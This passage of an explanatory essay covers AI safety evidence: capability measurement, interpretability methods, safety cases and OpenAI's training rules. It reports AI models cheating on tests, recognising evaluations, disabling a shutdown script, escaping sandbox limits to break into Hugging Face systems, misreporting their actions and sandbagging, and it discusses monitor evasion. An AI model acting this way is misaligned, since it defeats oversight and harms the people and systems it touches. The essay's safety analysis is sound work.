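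This makes the estimate unstable. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. If it completes 18 out of 20 four-hour tasks, its odds are 9 to 1, and they fall to even at 36 hours. If it completes 19, its odds are 19 to 1 and fall to even at 76 hours, so one extra success roughly doubles the estimated horizon.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. That ranking is reasonable as a measure of how much work Sol will do without cheating when given a task. But it may be quite wrong about what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly.

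METR handled this well. It published all three figures, identified the one that followed its usual rule, and said that none was a robust measurement. It also considered other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when judging Sol's capabilities. The measure still has a serious problem, because it is now most needed for long tasks, and the estimate for Sol depended more on a scoring rule than on anything METR had observed about the model's ability.

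### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Testing shows what a model does, while interpretability researchers try to explain how its internal workings produce that behaviour. This is difficult partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and pictures of cats. Researchers try to separate these responses with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the outputs of many units as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as French text or an insult.

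The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original outputs. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful.

The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task. It had predicted that a detector built from a few understandable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The usual baseline for such tasks is a linear probe, which multiplies each unit's output by a weight and adds the results.

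Other researchers found similar results in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, compared detectors on 113 datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. *AxBench*, by researchers at Stanford, compared ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept. Asking the model to do so worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

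These results count strongly against using sparse autoencoders to detect something that researchers can already name. They are much weaker evidence against using the autoencoders to find something nobody has thought of, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of its target. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model, and to find that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or place.

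### What would count as progress in interpretability

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how these results had changed their approach. They had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now try the simplest methods first, and they count a project as progress if it succeeds at a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for a real safety problem.

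The leading example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests. It had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, only one of which suggested a test. They then subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran, and the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this subtraction.

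The 8 per cent figure is strong evidence that the earlier result of zero was misleading. It is weaker evidence of how often the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, changing a model's internal activity may have side effects. One check is to make random changes of the same size and see whether the model misbehaves as often.

Some projects need no access to a model's internals. In an experiment by Nanda's team, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Their explanation passed a test it could have failed, but the test does not rule out every alternative, because a model that resisted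 shutdown for another reason might also obey a firmer order.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Leo Gao works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares behavioural tests to printing a few values from a faulty program, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows everything. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on future models.

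Gao counts it as progress when explanations pass increasingly strict tests. One test replaces a network's internal values with values predicted from a written explanation and checks whether the network still performs well. Another switches off every part of the network outside the proposed mechanism, or circuit, by fixing each at its average value. If the circuit explains the behaviour, the network should still produce it.

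Gao gives evidence of improvement. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Their circuit used more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and units. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team used new networks that it had trained to be easy to understand. Gao also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests so far.

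A commenter on his post doubted that complete understanding is possible. To be certain of an answer about a network, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer, and no one can take in that much detail. Another commenter defended the goal of complete understanding, arguing that if developers use a partial signal to correct a model, the model may learn to avoid detection by that signal, while a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

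In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think both camps have often studied AI models at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour briefly enough for people to grasp. Any short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

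Some explanations of AI models had never been severely tested. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. For some methods, the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In another study, researchers spent months finding the units in a 70-billion-parameter model that were involved in one task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

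Hendrycks and Hiscott would count it as progress if researchers could identify and control a model's behaviour using patterns of activity across many units. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering. The subtraction that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is one such technique, so it supports their position as well as Nanda's. But their objection about unusual cases also applies to their own approach, because a pattern that usually accompanies dishonesty may be absent when a model lies in an unfamiliar way. A short explanation can be useful without covering the whole model if it states which behaviour it covers and how often it is wrong. The compact proofs about small transformers did this with a guaranteed accuracy.

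Judging methods by practical results has its own risks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that comparison with simple baselines favours methods that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

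Nanda's team allows for curiosity but recommends setting a time limit and then looking for an objective test of the findings. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the test can be any surprising prediction about the model and needn't have an immediate use. A company choosing a detector to install today should decide by comparing the options with a simple baseline. That comparison should count for less when judging whether an explanation is true, because a true explanation may be no better than a linear probe at detecting harmful messages.

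### Keeping account of what nobody knows

A company may have to use a partial result before researchers agree on how good it is. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes rules for using such results in computer security, where AI agents now write code and change access permissions faster than people can review the changes. Dykstra argues that partial understanding is unavoidable and becomes dangerous when people mistake it for sufficient understanding.

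One of his examples is an AI-assisted software update for a device that delivers insulin. The table shows how his six conditions might apply to an update that fixes a security flaw:

| Condition | What the manufacturer might record or do |
|---|---|
| Limited scope and stated assumptions | The tests cover the security flaw and assume that the glucose sensor is working |
| Evidence people can inspect | Engineers can read the changes and repeat the tests without relying on the AI's summary |
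| Assigned responsibility | A named manager accepts the remaining risk |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody has tested the update when blood sugar is low and the connection fails |
| Ability to act | Clinicians can pause the update or restore the old version |
| Maintenance over time | A new sensor model triggers new tests |

Dykstra also wants whoever checks the work to be independent of the AI that did it. If one agent writes the update, the tests and the report, a good result may show only that the three are consistent with each other. He suggests that auditors test the record-keeping by changing something, such as the sensor software, and timing how long the organisation takes to notice which of its claims no longer hold.

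These conditions would prevent some common mistakes, but they don't set a standard for the evidence. A manufacturer could meet all six with a single weak test, as long as it described the test honestly. Dykstra leaves open how to measure accountable partial understanding, and he notes that competition and fear of legal liability give companies reasons to record fewer unknowns than they should. A list of unknowns also can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

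### False confidence

Partial knowledge can leave people worse off if it makes them less careful. Suppose reviewers who read a model's conversations catch 50 per cent of its lies. Their company then buys a lie detector that catches 80 per cent in tests, and the reviewers relax and catch only 10 per cent of whatever it misses. Together they catch 82 per cent of the lies. But if the next model lies in a new way and the detector catches only 10 per cent, the total falls to 19 per cent, far below the 50 per cent the reviewers caught on their own.

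According to Google DeepMind, if the lies in a benchmark all come with explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", a detector that looks for admissions will score very well but miss a model that plans its deception more carefully.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations of an AI's output led people to rely too much on the AI and make worse decisions, although the designers of those explanations had assumed they would help. Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less, even though only such studies can show whether an interpretability tool makes its users overconfident.

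Developers can reduce this risk by testing the tool and its users together. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could tell when a team was wrong. Similar experiments could compare teams with and without the tool, and include models with no hidden goal to see how often each team reports one anyway. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident during training.

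## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

A lie detector that beats every simpler method is progress, but the company that installs it still has to decide whether its model is safe enough to use. OpenAI faced this kind of decision in the summer of 2026, after its models got around limits on their internet access during cybersecurity tests in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform.

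Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. During the two-week pause, the company tightened its research environments and expanded a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token. Despite these improvements, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model acts as its developers intend.

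### A safety case for one bedroom

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases could also help companies and governments manage the most advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds to the definition that the argument should be defensible. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three parts: a claim, which is a statement that is true or false; evidence, such as a test result; and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

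Suppose a care home wants a trained network to run the heater in one bedroom for one winter. As in the earlier example, a small program overrides the network whenever the thermometer reads above 21 degrees. The program sends a radio command to a relay, a switch that cuts the heater's power. The top claim is that the heating will not take the room above 25 degrees that winter. The manager decides in advance to accept at most a 2 per cent chance that it will.

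The top claim follows from three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| If the room and equipment match the model and the relay works, the program prevents overheating despite radio interference | A proof | At most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The relay cuts the power when it receives the command | Tests of 3,000 relays, each through a winter's worth of switching, with no failures | About 1 in 3,000 |
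| The room and equipment match the model | A heating engineer's judgement after an inspection | 1 in 20 |

The safety case also lists assumptions, such as that the relay in the bedroom is like the 3,000 tested in the laboratory. The engineer records a doubt as well, because she inspected the room before the resident moved in. If someone puts a wardrobe in front of the thermometer, it may read several degrees too low.

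By the 3/n rule, the manager can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one relay in 1,000 fails in a winter. But to combine this evidence with the rest, she needs the probability that the relay in this bedroom will fail. The formula that gave an 11 in 12 chance of another success after ten successes out of ten gives 3,001 in 3,002 after 3,000 out of 3,000, so the chance of failure is about 1 in 3,000.

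### Adding up the doubts

The heating can overheat the room only if at least one subclaim fails. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of overheating is at most

0.000001 + 0.00033 + 0.05 ≈ 0.0503

or about 5 per cent. This is more than the manager will accept. The calculation doesn't assume that the failures are independent. If two of them tend to happen together, the sum counts those cases twice, which only makes it more cautious.

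Almost all of the 5 per cent comes from the engineer's doubt, which is 50,000 times the proved bound. If a better proof lowered that bound to one in a billion, the total would still be 5.03 per cent. But if the engineer returns after the resident has moved in, finds the thermometer clear and lowers her doubt to 1 per cent, the total falls to 1.03 per cent, which the manager can accept.

The true chance of failure may be well below the sum, because a false assumption doesn't always cause a failure. For instance, the conclusion of the earlier thermostat proof would still hold if the delay were hundreds of times longer than assumed. But the manager can use a lower estimate only if somebody shows which errors are harmless.

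The sum can also be too low if the table leaves out a way to fail. Lightning could damage the computer that runs the program, and a fault in the proof checker could have let a bad proof through. The manager can add a line for everything nobody has thought of, but she will have little basis for the number she puts in it.

A second safeguard can also lower the total. Suppose the heater has its own cut-out, which fails in at most 2 per cent of the cases where the first system fails. The bound then falls from 5.03 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The 2 per cent limit won't hold if the same wardrobe blocks both the thermometer and the cut-out.

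OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach to AI. The company uses several layers of protection to depend less on any one of them, and says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running models) alone. The heater calculation suggests asking how often monitoring catches a model that has already escaped its sandbox, because a model capable enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitor.

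### Sorting the evidence about AI

Safety cases for AI use more kinds of evidence than the three in the bedroom. Lee and colleagues sort it into seven families, which can overlap. The examples here come from cases discussed above:

| Family of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Empirical | The tests of 3,000 relays |
| Mechanistic | An explanation of how a small transformer finds the largest number |
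| Comparative | Death rates for driverless cars and human drivers |
| Expert-driven | The engineer's inspection |
| Formal methods | The proof about the override program |
| Operational or field data | Records of how hard drivers brake on real roads |
| Model-based | A simulation of a table-tennis robot |

Lee and colleagues also explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Engineers specify what an aircraft part should do before they build it, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. When a company builds a product on somebody else's model, that model may change without notice, so the company's safety evidence describes an older version.

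Many tasks also have no agreed right answer to test against. Developers then often argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces, which nobody certified either. This is a reasonable argument for replacing a careless human process, but it does little to rule out dangers that the old process didn't have.

A comparison can be more useful as a reason to stop. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The new model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could see that the new model was worse without knowing exactly how dangerous either model was.

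There is much less evidence for a positive case. In the Singapore Consensus, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods cannot give strong assurances about the most advanced models. They also say that the science of trustworthy AI does not yet cover all the risks and that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world. Simple choices in experimental design can greatly change the results of evaluations of a model's values. Song, Xue and colleagues call the quantitative assessment of AI risks an important open area of research, and they consider technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for safety.

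*Toward safety cases for AI scheming* introduces a 2024 sketch of an argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming (secretly working against its developers). According to the post, the sketch still lacks details that a strong safety case would need.

### OpenAI's conditions for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run that trains the most advanced ("frontier") models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally amount to safety cases, but calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

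The documents should cover how developers align, contain and monitor the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details. Developers should use people and AI agents to find training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which that blocks progress. They should use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deploying a model inside or outside the company.

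According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also requires another team member to write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

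These rules mostly govern how people gather and review evidence. Following them would make a bad argument easier to catch, but a team could follow them all and still have too little evidence. thezvi thinks fully implementing them would be a large improvement, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on lists of risks.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development.

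### Biased arguments and invented numbers

People who have to build an argument for safety may look only for reasons that support it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the objection that this task rewards motivated reasoning over objective assessment. This happened with the safety case for Britain's fleet of Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006, not long after engineers had completed it, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

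Haddon-Cave recommended renaming such arguments "risk cases" rather than abandoning them, because the new name would direct engineers' attention to what could go wrong. A dissenting report has the same purpose. In the same discussion of safety cases, the researcher Joshua Clymer argues that most of their value comes from clearer thinking. Working on them drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

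Critics can also ask where the numbers come from. The engineer's 5 per cent would have a good basis if she had approved 200 similar rooms and later visits had shown that the assumptions were false for ten of them. Nobody has such a record for a new kind of AI, and an expert may choose 5 per cent because it sounds modest.

The best reply is to check how much the decision depends on the number. The manager would reject the heating system whether the engineer's doubt was 3 or 10 per cent, so she doesn't need an exact figure to know the evidence is insufficient. If the plausible range runs from 0.5 to 10 per cent, she can't yet decide, and she should say so. Leaving the number out would be worse, because the proof's one in a million would then be the most prominent figure in the case.

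A company might also decide to release a product before writing the argument for it. It could pick the tests that the product passed and choose a limit just above the measured risk. Such evidence is weak by Mayo's standard, because the argument would have looked good even if the product were dangerous. The remedy is to set the limit before seeing the results, as the care-home manager did, and to give reviewers the power to stop the work.

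OpenAI's proposed vetoes would do the latter, although its own employees would hold them. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Outsiders can judge such a process partly by whether it ever stops anything. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that its testing can change the outcome.

### Who has to provide the evidence

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because it then determines whether a system can go ahead. Developers have to wait if they bear the burden, but if their critics bear it, developers may proceed until somebody shows that the system is dangerous.

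Tegmark and Omohundro place the burden entirely on the developers of AGI. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, applies a similar standard to training. He complains that OpenAI assumes its training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. In his view, the company should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and any difficulty in guaranteeing this is the company's problem.

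There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They can inspect the model, they profit if it succeeds, and other people may bear much of the damage if it fails. But a guarantee against all interference is probably impossible, so requiring one would amount to a ban. Delay can also harm people, as it would have in Semmelweis's clinic.

thezvi suggests a compromise based on the size of the possible damage. If it is limited to an amount that OpenAI can easily pay, and OpenAI does pay, he would accept some risk of interference. If it has no limit, he thinks the situation may be very different. This seems right for damage that money can repair, such as a website that is offline for an hour, although someone still has to show that the damage will stay within the limit.

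The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described an easier way to meet the burden of proof. It said in an earlier statement that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing this were enough. Once a model has those abilities, its developer needs evidence that the safeguards work. The tests also have to show what the model can do when it tries, since it could deliberately underperform. OpenAI lists this behavior, called sandbagging, among the risks it is still learning to measure.

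### Stakes, scale and second chances

How much evidence is enough depends on what people could gain or lose. Suppose a system brings a benefit B if it works and causes a loss L if it fails, both measured on the same scale. With a probability of failure p, the expected result of using it is (1 − p)B − pL. This is better than doing nothing only if

p < B/(B + L)

If the loss is nine times the benefit, the probability of failure must be below 10 per cent, so the bedroom's original 5 per cent would be acceptable. If the loss is 999,999 times the benefit, the limit is one in a million, and the same evidence is not enough because 5 per cent is about 50,000 times that limit.

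Scale matters too, especially when every copy of a system shares the same flaw. *Science of Safe AI* observes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars running software that makes the same dangerous choice. Suppose a company installs the heating system in 1,000 bedrooms. If each room has a separate 5 per cent chance of a false assumption, about 50 will have one, and engineers can fix them as they find them. But if the doubt is about something all the rooms share, such as the true power of one model of heater, there is a 95 per cent chance that no room is affected and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are. The average is 50 in both cases, but only the second carries a realistic chance of every room overheating at once. Copies of an AI model are more like the second case because they can all share the same flaw.

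People can accept weaker evidence when they can notice a mistake and undo it. If a nurse checks the bedroom every few hours, each failure is less serious, so a month's trial risks little and may reveal the wardrobe. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot get every copy back. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria. It requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented routes to severe harm.

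Imposing a precaution can also require weaker evidence than removing one. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its stricter monitoring to all use of its Astra model with tools, after deciding only that the model *might* have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. A needless precaution usually wastes time and money. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computation it covered.

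OpenAI applies a stricter standard to AI that improves itself without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company saying that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". One reason is that people could lose practical control over AI development and then be unable to correct the mistake.

The formula is less helpful for losses of that size. If L is unlimited, any probability of failure above zero is too high, and the same reasoning can rule out waiting if someone thinks delay might also lead to catastrophe. A regulator can instead set a fixed limit on the probability, as aviation regulators do, but a safety case will not meet a limit of one in a million if there is a 5 per cent chance that its assumptions are wrong.

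Developers who can't be more certain how a model will behave can still limit the damage it could do. In November 2026, OpenAI said that, given the current state of alignment research and monitoring, the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. Its teams use their strongest models to test whether this isolation holds, which is easier to check than what a model would do if it escaped.
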